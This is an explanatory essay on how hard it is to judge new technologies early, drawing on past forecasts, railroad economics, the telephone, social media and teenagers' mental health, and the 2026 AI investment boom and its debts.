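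It is even more useful to compare companies that redesigned their work with companies that only bought the equipment. If a technology's gains are only delayed, the first group should be gaining while the second gains little, as happened with electric motors. If companies that have reorganised thoroughly still gain nothing after several years, waiting for the rest to reorganise is unlikely to help. In a real shift, early losses should also shrink as suppliers and consultants learn from the first adopters' mistakes, and companies that have tried the technology should be buying more of it with their own money, since they know best whether it works.

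Gains that spread across many industries are stronger evidence but arrive later. David and Wright contrast the 1920s, when almost every branch of manufacturing improved together, with the 1970s and 1980s, when productivity growth was concentrated in a few industries. When Solow made his remark, computers had not yet had the broad effect that electricity had in the 1920s, but electricity had not had that effect by 1910 either.

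## How often have confident verdicts been wrong, and in which direction?

Confident verdicts on new technologies have often been wrong, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Researchers who scored old forecasts put the share that came true at anywhere from 12 to 76 per cent, and their figures differ largely because they counted success differently. Outside computing and communications, forecasters usually expected too much, though that mistake is easier to detect in these studies than expecting too little.

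Sceptics' mistakes are better known because of survivorship bias. Anyone who uses the internet can see that a columnist who dismissed it in 1995 was wrong, but few people remember the experts who expected engineers to dig with nuclear explosives.

### Technologies that disappointed

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He gave no date and may have meant nuclear fusion, which still supplies no commercial power. America's first full-scale nuclear plant did not open until 1957, so he had no record of what such a plant cost to run. C. Guy Suits, director of research at General Electric, had already warned in 1951 that nuclear power would be expensive. Even free fuel could not make electricity nearly free, because customers also pay for the power station and the wires.

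The optimism lasted two more decades. The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener suspected in 1967 that fast-breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, would be widely built in the 1980s and 1990s (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). In the early 1970s the Commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors of all kinds by 2000. The country had about 100 in 2000, and they supplied a fifth of its electricity.

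Forecasts of what American nuclear plants would cost were far too low, although the technology worked. General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants in the mid-1960s at low fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but utilities took those prices as evidence of what later plants would cost. For 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977, utilities paid about $145 billion at 1990 prices instead of the $45 billion they had expected. Safety rules changed during construction, and nearly every plant had its own design. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after 1973, so utilities were cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. France, which built many reactors to a few standard designs, has drawn most of its electricity from them since the 1980s.

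Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, had better early evidence behind them. From 1980 Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to work out which parts each computer order needed, and estimated that the system saved tens of millions of dollars a year. By 1985 companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI. Japan's government had started its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason, translate and understand speech. The United States responded with its own programme, planned to cost about $1 billion.

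Japan spent more than $400 million on the project over ten years, then offered the software free. By then ordinary computers had become cheaper and more useful than the project's specialised ones. Companies had also found that expert systems were expensive to maintain. XCON grew to thousands of rules, and staff had to rewrite many of them every year as Digital's products changed. XCON did save money, but configuring computers was unusually well suited to an expert system because the parts were known and there were clear right answers. In 1985, people could therefore have confirmed all of Digital's figures and still drawn the wrong conclusion about other companies.

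Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to reflect its focus on the metaverse, a proposed network of shared virtual worlds. The next year, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that the metaverse could be worth up to $5 trillion by 2030. Meta's division for virtual worlds, headsets and smart glasses lost about $40 billion from 2021 to 2023. Early signs of weak demand came in October 2022, when leaked internal documents showed that fewer than 200,000 people a month were using Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual world, and that most visitors did not return after the first month. The company had hoped for 500,000 monthly users by the end of the year. Headsets were tiring to wear, and people could already meet their friends in video calls and online games.

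In a 1992 government survey, Japanese experts predicted that by 2005 ordinary people in distant places would be able to share a virtual space. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) lists this among the topics that came true at least partly, which is fair, since online worlds existed by 2005. But a forecast that a technology will exist can be right even if most people turn out not to want it.

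### Technologies dismissed too soon

In 1900 American manufacturers built 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol ones. Petrol cars won within about fifteen years because they went further, became much cheaper and, from 1912, could start without a hand crank. Anyone who called the electric car a failure in 1920 was right for the next ninety years. The lithium-ion batteries that eventually made it practical first went on sale in 1991.

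The second attempt also looked like a failure at first. In 2011 President Obama set a goal of a million electric cars on American roads by 2015, but drivers had bought only about 400,000 by then. Better Place, which had raised about $850 million to build stations for swapping batteries, went bankrupt in 2013. Total American sales passed a million in 2018, three years late. In 2024 people around the world bought about 17 million electric and plug-in hybrid cars, more than a fifth of all new cars.

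Neural networks, programs that learn from examples and are loosely modelled on brain cells, were also slow to gain acceptance. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest ones cannot do some easy tasks, such as telling whether two inputs differ. They also suspected, wrongly, that adding layers would not help much. By the late 1990s neural networks were reading millions of bank cheques a day, yet many AI researchers preferred other methods. Then in 2012 a network with many layers, running on graphics chips made for video games, won a photograph-labelling contest with an error rate of 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. The sceptics had been right about what neural networks could do at the time, but the 2012 network was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, with far more data and computing power than earlier researchers could have used.

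Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades, wrote in Newsweek in February 1995 that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. He pointed out that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, and that nobody had a trustworthy way to pay online. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 the internet would prove to have affected the economy no more than the fax machine. Stoll's facts were reasonable when he wrote, but by 2000 e-commerce brought in $446 billion a year in 2020 dollars, according to Vinsel and Funk's *Blinded by the Hype*.

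### Wrong or too early

In June 2022 Vinsel and Funk used that figure to judge newer technologies. AI had sales of $17 billion a year, virtual reality $16 billion and blockchain $1.9 billion, all far below e-commerce in 2000. They concluded that customers were not buying these technologies in large numbers and that hype had produced an "unproductive bubble". Virtual reality has remained a disappointment, but ChatGPT appeared five months later and gained hundreds of millions of users. Vinsel and Funk cared mainly about productivity, where evidence takes longer to appear, but their test barely distinguished AI from virtual reality, since their sales were only $1 billion apart. Stoll's comparison with the mall had the same weakness, because every new market starts small.

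The verdict on a forecast can also depend on when it is checked. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up the sales of technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had picked as breakthroughs between 2001 and 2005. Using mostly 2015 figures, Funk put sales of natural language processing, a 2001 pick, at only $1 billion to $5 billion. The field later produced ChatGPT, so the pick looks much better now.

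A missed date can also be the first of many. Japanese experts have repeatedly predicted a treatment that stops cancers from spreading, and Yokoo found that they had pushed back the expected date in every survey. We can't tell from this record whether the treatment will arrive in ten years or never. Neural networks and electric cars had similar records in 1980.

### How researchers scored old forecasts

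Scoring many forecasts together avoids relying on famous cases. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener had called very likely by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts made by different methods and over different periods. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) took predictions about 2020 from five sources, including a novel. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) covered predictions by Americans.

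| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations, listed in 1967 for 2000 | Eight judges agreed, on average, that it had happened | About 45% |
| Yokoo | 4,320 topics in five Japanese surveys, 1971–1992 | At least partly realised | About 70% |
| Fye and colleagues | Forecasts that named a year | Happened close to that year | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
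| Funk | 33 magazine picks, 2001–2005 | Sales above $10 billion, mostly in 2015 | 12% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts, 1990s for 2020 | A working system existed | 76% on average |

Much of the spread comes from how each study defined success. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as a success if any country had a tested system, if it was on sale or if someone was using it experimentally, and they gave partial credit. Concorde would have passed that test but not Funk's. Fye and colleagues allowed a timing error of up to 30 per cent of the forecast period, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded only if the event came between 2007 and 2013. If the technology had arrived in 2005, the forecast would have failed their test but passed Kott and Perconti's.

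Counting partial successes makes the most difference in the Japanese surveys. In the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), judges looking back about twenty years later rated 28 per cent of the first survey's topics as fully realised and 36 per cent as partly realised. For the fifth survey, the figures were 10 and 58 per cent. The totals are similar, but the experts' record looks much worse if only fully realised topics count. The institute has since scored 1,596 more topics, mostly from later surveys in the 1990s, and its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) again found that about 70 per cent were at least partly realised.

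Kott and Perconti's high score also reflects how they prepared the forecasts. They dropped vague statements and removed caveats such as "if research goes well". The ten assessors were all senior civilian scientists working for the US Army, and they judged the technology of 2020 two years early.

Despite these differences, four of the studies agree that forecasts about information technology are more accurate than others. Albright found that about 80 per cent of forecasts about computing and communications were right, against less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87 per cent for forecasts about technologies such as sensors and communications, and 65 per cent for physical ones such as weapons and vehicles. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, and in Japan, forecasts about transport and energy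 had low success rates.

Accuracy also depended on the forecasting method. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while surveys of experts were better at predicting whether it would happen at all. But Wise found that specialists in a field predicted it no better than other people did.

Forecasters have also been much too confident. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the predictions on their list, but about 45 per cent of the list came true. Muehlhauser rejects the milder reading that they meant only that each innovation had a good chance, because they gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83 per cent. The predictions that failed worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

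Most of these studies score only what forecasters said would happen, so they miss technologies that nobody predicted. Funk made a partial check and found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion that the magazine had never picked, including smartphones and cloud computing. That was twice as many as it had picked correctly. He chose the eight with hindsight, but they show that forecasters can overrate the technologies they pick while missing others that succeed. The Japanese experts were too cautious about cloning. In a survey taken just before researchers in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, they expected scientists to clone livestock from body cells in 2015. Yokoo points out that surveys of this kind report the middle opinion, which hides the few experts who see a breakthrough coming.

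Sceptics have no better record. Wise found that predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* warns against drawing strong conclusions from any of these studies. Many old forecasts were too vague to score, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. The studies also lack a baseline, such as the guesses of ordinary educated people at the time, so a high score may only mean the predictions were easy.

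### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who led a Californian forecasting organisation called the Institute for the Future, said that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, thinks Amara may have been saying it since the 1960s. In 1965 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider already called a similar saying a modern maxim.

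Digitopoly's *Amara’s Law* (2026) gives a plausible explanation. Engineers underestimate the ordinary obstacles to a new product, such as purchasing rules, training and copyright law. They also fail to foresee what people will build once those obstacles are gone. The music service Napster showed that people wanted music online, but years of lawsuits followed before streaming reorganised the industry.

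Simple arithmetic can produce the same pattern. Suppose a forecaster expects a technology to gain 2 million users every year, but it starts with 100,000 and doubles yearly. After five years the forecast is 10 million and the true figure is 3.2 million, but after eight years the forecast is 16 million and the true figure is 25.6 million. If growth had stopped at 3.2 million, the forecast would have been too high in the long run as well.

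Digitopoly's main examples are all successes, and the law fails for technologies that never take off. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that extending the trends of 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in transport, medicines and new materials, and underestimated it only in electronics. These were long-run overestimates, covering about thirty years. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007), in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, also found errors in both directions. Factories in the 1980s adopted integrated production systems less than forecasters had hoped, while the internet spread much faster than expected in the 1990s.

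Nobody seems to have tested the law directly. The closest evidence comes from Fye and colleagues, who found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. That counts against a general habit of expecting things too soon. But the study compared dates, not the size of effects, and averaging all the forecasts together could hide opposite errors at short and long range. A proper test would need technologies chosen before anyone knew which would succeed, forecasts of their effects at both ranges, and a date for the long run fixed in advance.

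### What was visible beforehand

Falling costs are the most promising early sign. Albright suggests that forecasts about computing did well because people in 1967 could already see its costs falling and its capabilities growing. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and MIT later tested several mathematical laws of technological progress on 62 technologies and found that progress was fairly predictable, according to Scientific American's *Moore’s Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors*. Under one common rule, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. At 20 per cent per doubling, ten doublings cut the cost by 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰), roughly the fall in the price of electric car batteries between 2010 and 2024. By contrast, the cost of building American reactors was rising in the 1970s.

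This sign has exceptions. Computers were getting cheaper throughout the expert-systems boom, but the labour needed to maintain the systems' rules was not. Most technologies with long cost records are ones that people kept buying, so the pattern may be weaker among those that disappeared. A low price also doesn't necessarily mean a low cost, as the utilities that bought reactors learned. Vinsel and Funk make the same point about the ride-hailing company Uber, which kept fares artificially low and had lost $29.5 billion by 2022.

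Testing whether people kept using a technology without a subsidy would have correctly separated the internet, where people kept paying for access, from Horizon Worlds, where most visitors left within a month. The same test would have underrated electric cars, which depended on tax credits in 2012, and overrated expert systems, which Digital kept using for years because they saved it money. Repeat use shows that a technology works for its current users, who may be unlike everyone else.

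Unplanned uses may show that a technology could spread more widely. Email became one of the most popular uses of a network that the American government had built mainly for sharing computers. Digitopoly describes a smaller example. VideaHealth makes software that finds cavities in X-rays, and dentists liked its coloured overlays because they could show them to patients who were reluctant to have a filling. But people find some unexpected uses for almost any product, and nobody has counted them for technologies that failed.

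Adding commercial information to a forecast can make it less accurate. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tried to predict which technical capabilities would advance in each year from 2005 to 2023. Adding twenty indicators about products on the market to four measures of past technical progress made the predictions less accurate in most years. It also made the high-probability predictions overconfident. The study concerns technical advances, so the same indicators might still help predict sales.

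Six famous cases are too few to test any of these signs, especially when everyone knows how they turned out. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, proposes recording predictions so that nobody can change them later, along with the rule for judging them and the result expected by chance. When his company's software was run on past medical literature, 85 of its 120 picks were topics whose yearly number of papers at least tripled within three years. Random picks from the same candidates would have included about 27 such topics, and random picks from all topics only about 2. Comparing the software with random picks from all topics would have made it look 47 times better than chance instead of about three times. Gracia knew the outcomes while developing the software, so the real test is the sealed predictions that he will judge in 2029 and 2030.

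## Why is a technology's effect on society hard to judge within a few years?

A technology's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Waiting lets people see more of what happened, but nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Economists' estimates of how much smaller the American economy of 1890 would have been without railroads still range from about 3 to 27 per cent. Judging a technology in its first few years is even harder, because the technology, its users and its uses are all likely to change.

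### America without railroads

Railroads carried goods to nearly every part of the United States by 1890, and many historians considered them indispensable to the country's growth. In the early 1960s the economic historian Robert Fogel objected that wide use does not prove importance. As Leunig (2010) explains in *Social savings*, Fogel argued that if railroads had been just as good as canals and only slightly cheaper, the country would have lost little without them, even though everyone would have used them.

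Fogel therefore estimated what he called the social saving, the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places by the next best means. If P₀ is the price of that alternative, P₁ the railroad's price and Q the amount the railroads carried, then

social saving = (P₀ − P₁) × Q

If a million people get something for $8 instead of $10, for example, the social saving is $2 million.

The estimated saving from railroads depends heavily on what people would have used instead. If wagons had been the only alternative, the saving in 1890 would have been more than a third of national income. But Americans also had rivers and canals, and Fogel studied the terrain to find routes for another 5,000 miles of canal that would have been worth digging without railroads. He put the saving for all freight at no more than 4.7 per cent of national output. An economy growing at 4 per cent a year would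 make up a loss of that size in little more than a year.

Fogel meant this as an upper limit, because people would have shipped less if shipping had cost more. But the calculation leaves out what cheap transport allowed other businesses to do. By 1897, almost seventy years after America's first passenger railroads opened, the mail-order company Sears was offering perhaps 40,000 products in its catalogue. It needed fast, reliable delivery to sell on that scale.

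Comparing places that had railroads with places that didn't can't fill this gap, because a new line also affects distant towns by bringing them customers or competitors. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, dealt with the problem by calculating each county's "market access", a measure of how cheaply it could trade with everywhere else. In the simplified form that Hornbeck (2025) gives in *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, it is

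market access = L₁/τ₁^θ + L₂/τ₂^θ + L₃/τ₃^θ + …

Each L is the population of another county. Each τ is the factor by which transport multiplies the price of goods traded with that county, so a τ of 1.5 means that transport adds 50% to the price. The exponent θ measures how sharply trade falls as transport costs rise. Suppose θ is 2 and transport to or from a city of 90,000 people triples the price of goods. The city then adds 90,000/3², or 10,000, to a county's market access. If a railroad cuts τ from 3 to 1.5, the city adds 40,000, even if the new track is hundreds of miles from the county.

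Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated how farmland values responded to changes in market access, then calculated that farmland would have been worth 60 per cent less without the railroads. As a yearly loss, that comes to only 3.2 per cent of national output, close to Fogel's estimate.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, reached a much larger figure by dropping the earlier studies' assumption that an extra dollar spent on materials, labour or equipment produces exactly a dollar's worth of goods. Census records suggested that American manufacturers typically spent only about $80 for every $100 of goods they sold. High markups or difficulty borrowing may have kept them smaller than they should have been. If a railroad brings such a factory enough customers to double its size, the surplus of output over cost rises from $20 to $40, a gain that neither transport savings nor land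 values include.

The size of the total then depends on how many people would have lived in a country without railroads.

| Population in 1890 without railroads | Loss of national productivity | Loss of workers' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.5% | 33% |
| 33% smaller | 14% | 22% |
| 51% smaller | 20% | 13% |
| 66% smaller | 26.7% | None |

In the last row, enough people leave or never come to keep real wages at their actual level. In the first row, everyone stays and crowds into the places that boats can reach. The smallest loss of productivity therefore comes with the largest loss for each worker, so quoting either end of the range also means choosing whose loss to count. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the true effect is somewhere in between.

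Population explains only part of the disagreement, since Donaldson and Hornbeck also let it shrink, by 58 per cent. The rest comes from the gap between what inputs cost and the value of what they produced. Hornbeck and Rotemberg measured this gap in manufacturing and assumed that farms had a similar one. If only factories had it, their estimate of the loss without railways falls from 26.7 per cent to 16.5. Fogel's extra canals would have reduced the loss only from 26.7 per cent to 23.5. Better records might narrow some of these differences, but no record can show how many immigrants would have come to an America without railways.

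Railroad companies' accounts would have been a poor guide to the railroads' effect on society. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the companies kept only 7 per cent of the return that society earned on the railroads, which is consistent with British shareholders' poor returns after the Railway Mania.

### First versions and later uses

Fogel was studying a mature technology. Anyone judging a young one must also guess what it will become, and Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* gives several reasons why people guess badly.

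New technologies usually start out primitive. ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, filled a room more than 100 feet long and used 18,000 vacuum tubes, so experts who expected the world to need only a few computers were nearly right about computers like it. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

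People also find uses that the inventors never considered. British engineers developed the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people thought of it as a pump. It needed many improvements before it could power textile mills, and later trains and ships.

Some uses of a technology have to wait for another invention. Lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first saw no reason to patent the laser because light had never mattered to telephones. The laser became useful for telephones only once glass fibre was good enough to carry its light. The best transatlantic cable in 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, could carry 40,000.

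The old technology may improve too. Between 1850 and 1880, builders of wooden sailing ships responded to competition from steamships by redesigning the hulls and adding machinery that cut the crew needed by two thirds. A new technology's advantage can therefore shrink after people first measure it. The same problem affects estimates like Fogel's. He had to guess what canals would have cost in 1890 if engineers had spent the previous decades improving them, but most had moved on to railroads.

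Rosenberg deliberately chose his examples from the most important innovations, so in most of them people expected too little. The same reasons can also make people expect too much. Communications satellites seemed to have an excellent future until the 1980s, when fibre-optic cables took over much of the work people had expected satellites to do.

### Horses in the age of steam

The historian David Edgerton thinks the usual histories make new technologies hard to judge because they focus on invention and pay little attention to what people were using. In *Technology and Its Discontents*, published in strategy+business, he complains that we have little more than "excitable descriptions of the early life" of technologies that later spread widely. Such histories rarely cover failed inventions, even though most inventions fail.

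Horses are Edgerton's best example. Railroads increased the need for horses in cities, because trains delivered so much freight to stations that it took more horses to haul it the last few miles. In 1924 Britain's largest railway company owned about 10,000 locomotives and 10,000 horses. The number of horses on American farms rose from 11 million in 1880 to more than 21 million in 1915, according to Edgerton's *Creole technologies and global histories*, and at the peak about a third of farmland went to feeding them. The German army, famous for its tanks, had 1.2 million horses at the beginning of 1945.

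An observer in 1900 who looked only at the newest machines would have been wrong for several decades about whether railroads increased or reduced the use of horses. But counting what people use is not enough either, because Fogel's objection about trains also applies to horses. The count of twenty-one million horses shows how common they were, but how much they mattered depends on what farmers would have done without them. In 1915, when few farms had tractors, many farmers had no good alternative.

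### How the telephone became sociable

The telephone's promoters assumed that people would use it like the telegraph, for brief practical messages. Their first customers, mostly businesses and professionals such as doctors, seemed to confirm this. Ordinary users then began using it to chat with friends and relatives, despite resistance from the industry (Fischer, 1990). In 1909 a telephone manager in Seattle listened in on a sample of household calls and classed 30 per cent of them as idle gossip, which he wanted to reduce. For years, companies discouraged women from making such calls. They began to promote social calls in earnest only in the late 1920s, half a century after Bell's telephone patent.

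The first people to buy a technology tend to be those with the most money or the most pressing need for it. Later users may gain less from its original purpose and more from a use nobody had thought of at first. A careful study of telephone users in 1885 could have measured how much time doctors saved and still revealed almost nothing about the telephone's later effect on families.

Some early users of a technology also give it up. By 1920 about 39 per cent of American farms had a telephone, many on lines that farmers had put up themselves, but by 1940 only 25 per cent did. The Depression had left many farmers short of money, old lines were wearing out, and a family with a car could drive to see its neighbours. In 1920, before this decline, it would have been natural to conclude that the telephone had permanently changed rural life.

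The telephone's effects are also hard to separate from the car's. Both spread in the same decades and made it easier to keep in touch, so a change in friendships between 1900 and 1940 could be due to either. Comparing households with and without a telephone doesn't isolate its effect either, because those without one were poorer on average and could often use a neighbour's.

For his book *America Calling*, Fischer studied three Californian towns up to 1940 and concluded that the telephone had changed social life only modestly. People mostly used it to talk more often to those they already knew. The Journal of Industrial Teacher Education's *Book Review* of *America Calling* questions how he sampled some of his documents, so the details may be less reliable than the general picture. Fischer's conclusion was much milder than what people had hoped or feared at the time, and he reached it more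 than a century after the telephone was invented.

### Social media and teenagers' mental health

In a US government survey, 36 per cent of high school girls said in 2011 that they had felt persistently sad or hopeless during the past year, and 57 per cent said so in 2021. Smartphones and social media became part of most teenagers' lives over the same period, but researchers still disagree about whether they caused the change.

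The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were the main cause of the rise in unhappiness among American teenagers in the early 2010s. The timing fits, girls use social media more than boys and their unhappiness rose more, and several other countries saw similar trends. Haidt also describes plausible ways smartphones and social media could have this effect, such as by reducing sleep and time with friends in person.

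Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed the book in Nature, replied that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found small or mixed ones. Unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. Haidt and others objected that this figure combines boys with girls and social media with television.

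Even a perfect comparison of heavy and light users could miss most of the effect. Suppose that after social media arrives at a school, pupils stop meeting in the afternoons and everyone's loneliness score rises by 10 points, even among pupils without an account. Heavy users' scores rise by 1 additional point. A survey would find only a 1-point difference between heavy and light users, although heavy users are 11 points lonelier than they would have been without social media. By 2022, 95 per cent of American teenagers had access to a smartphone. The few who did not were a poor comparison group because they were unusual and their friends' phones still affected them.

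The example shows only that a large effect could be hidden. The surveys would look much the same if social media did little harm and something else was making teenagers sad. Comparing one decade with another captures effects on whole groups, but also the effects of everything else that changed. For instance, hospitals began to screen more girls for depression, which could explain some of the increase in recorded cases, though not the answers girls gave in an anonymous school survey.

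### The Collingridge dilemma

In a 1980 passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*, David Collingridge of the University of Aston wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. In 2004 a government could have set strict age limits for social media with little opposition, but it would have had no evidence that they were necessary. Twenty years later there was plenty of evidence, though people disputed it, and by then teenagers' friendships and many companies' advertising depended on the platforms.

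Technologies become hard to change because people build other things around them. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and carmakers designed engines that needed it. Removing the lead then meant changing refineries, filling stations and cars, and the country did not finish until 1996. Yet health experts had warned about lead by 1925. Sometimes people foresee a harm early but cannot prove it or cannot persuade those who profit from the technology.

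Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct rather than relying on better forecasting, as Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. That means keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised infrastructure.

When a new technology's effects are uncertain, it can be worth paying for a design that makes the technology less expensive to remove later. Suppose the technology has a one in five chance of proving harmful. Banning it now would sacrifice $300 million in benefits if it is harmless, an average cost of 0.8 × 300, or $240 million. Allowing it and removing it later if it proves harmful would cost $600 million in the bad case, an average of 0.2 × 600, or $120 million. Spending $30 million now on a more flexible design that cuts the cost of later removal to $100 million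 would reduce the average cost to 30 + 0.2 × 100, or $50 million.

The one-in-five chance of harm is the weakest assumption here, because Rosenberg thinks people facing a new technology often have no basis for even a rough probability. The flexible design is still the cheapest of the three for any chance of harm between 6 and 67 per cent, so choosing a design takes much less precision than forecasting the harm. But a government has to know roughly what kind of harm to prepare for, and small units can be expensive if the technology works best on a large scale.

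### What roll-outs and experiments can show

Researchers can learn a good deal early if a technology reaches some places before others. Facebook opened to students at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges over the next two and a half years. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined these dates with a long-running survey of students' health to estimate Facebook's effect on mental health. Suppose an index of poor mental health rises by 3 points at a college that has just got Facebook, and by 1 point over the same months at colleges still waiting for it. The difference of 2 points is an estimate of Facebook's effect, assuming the index would have risen equally at all the colleges without it.

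In a 2022 paper, Braghieri and his colleagues found that Facebook's arrival at a college worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. This is better evidence than a comparison of heavy and light users, because unhappiness may affect how much students use Facebook, but it did not affect when Facebook reached their college. The estimate also includes effects on students who never joined. The survey answers dated from 2008 or earlier, so someone could have produced a similar estimate before most teenagers had a smartphone.

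However, that estimate would have been for a different product and different people. Facebook in 2005 had no phone app and no endless feed of posts, and its users were college students, who may be less vulnerable than 13-year-olds. The comparison also covers only the first few terms, because once the last colleges had joined, no colleges without Facebook were left to compare.

Similar methods have worked for older technologies. *The Impact of Access to Rail Transportation on Agricultural Improvement* (2012) used county records and maps of the transport network to estimate that railroads caused at least a quarter, and possibly two thirds or more, of the increase in cultivable land in the American Midwest during the 1850s. But local gains overstate the national gain if some of the farmers would otherwise have cleared land elsewhere, which is why Donaldson and Hornbeck needed a model of the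 whole country.

Experiments give researchers more control. Before the 2018 American elections, Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Those who left gained about an hour a day and reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. Because the group was chosen at random, the difference can't be explained by happier people deciding to leave. But their friends were still on Facebook, and leaving might feel very different if their friends left too.

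A 2023 working paper by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues suggests that experiments on individuals can give a misleading picture of a technology's effect on society. College students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. But they were willing to pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, give it up. An experiment on individuals would have suggested that TikTok made these students better off, even though many of them wished that nobody had it. These amounts are the students' own valuations, though, and people can misjudge what will make them happy.

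Researchers could capture more of these group effects by randomly choosing whole schools or towns to get a technology first, but governments seldom arrange this. In December 2025, for example, Australia began requiring the largest social media platforms to keep out children under 16 nationwide, all at once. Researchers can compare Australian teenagers with those elsewhere, or with slightly older Australians, but those groups differ in other ways. The evidence would have been much clearer if a few states had started a year before the rest.

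Even a well-designed trial misses effects that appear only when a technology is in general use. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how these effects emerge as people build a technology into their economic and social lives. A trial in one town in 1850 could have measured a railroad's effect on the price of wheat, but not the effects of the Sears catalogue, which needed a national network and millions of customers. A trial also cannot show how a technology affects people later in life until they reach that age. Someone who was 13 in 2012 is about 27 now, so it is too early to know how growing up with a smartphone affects people in middle age.

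## Is the AI investment boom a bubble?

The AI boom has several features that have often preceded a crash, including share prices that doubled in two years and fast-growing debt. But it also has large profits, which most dot-com companies never had. Whether buyers have paid too much depends mainly on how long those profits last, and the steep fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 did not settle that.

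### Spending and debt

Some estimates put spending on AI infrastructure as high as $800 billion a year, according to *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026). If all of it went to projects in the United States, it would be about 2.5 per cent of US GDP. British railway companies spent 7.3 per cent of British GDP at their peak in 1847, but AI spending may still be far from its peak. The European Central Bank cites forecasts that the biggest American technology companies could spend a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026).

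America's giant cloud providers, known as hyperscalers, used to pay for data centres mostly out of their profits. In 2026, free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, turned negative at most of them, and they increasingly borrow to cover the gap.

Much of what the hyperscalers owe doesn't appear as debt. For example, a hyperscaler may sign a long lease on a data centre that another company will build. The builder borrows the money and uses the promised rent to reassure its lenders. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler records no liability until the building comes into use, although it has already promised to pay. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the ECB counted more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies in mid-2026, well above the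 liabilities on their balance sheets. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies, using a different method.

The companies will get buildings and chips in return for these payments. The ECB's list includes both buyers and sellers of computing, so one company's commitment may be another's future income. But the payments are largely fixed, while the income from AI is uncertain.

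The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80 per cent of the venture that built Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, so the full debt did not appear on Meta's balance sheet. The project's bonds had a fairly safe rating of A+ but yielded 6.58 per cent, perhaps because lenders saw more risk than the rating agency did.

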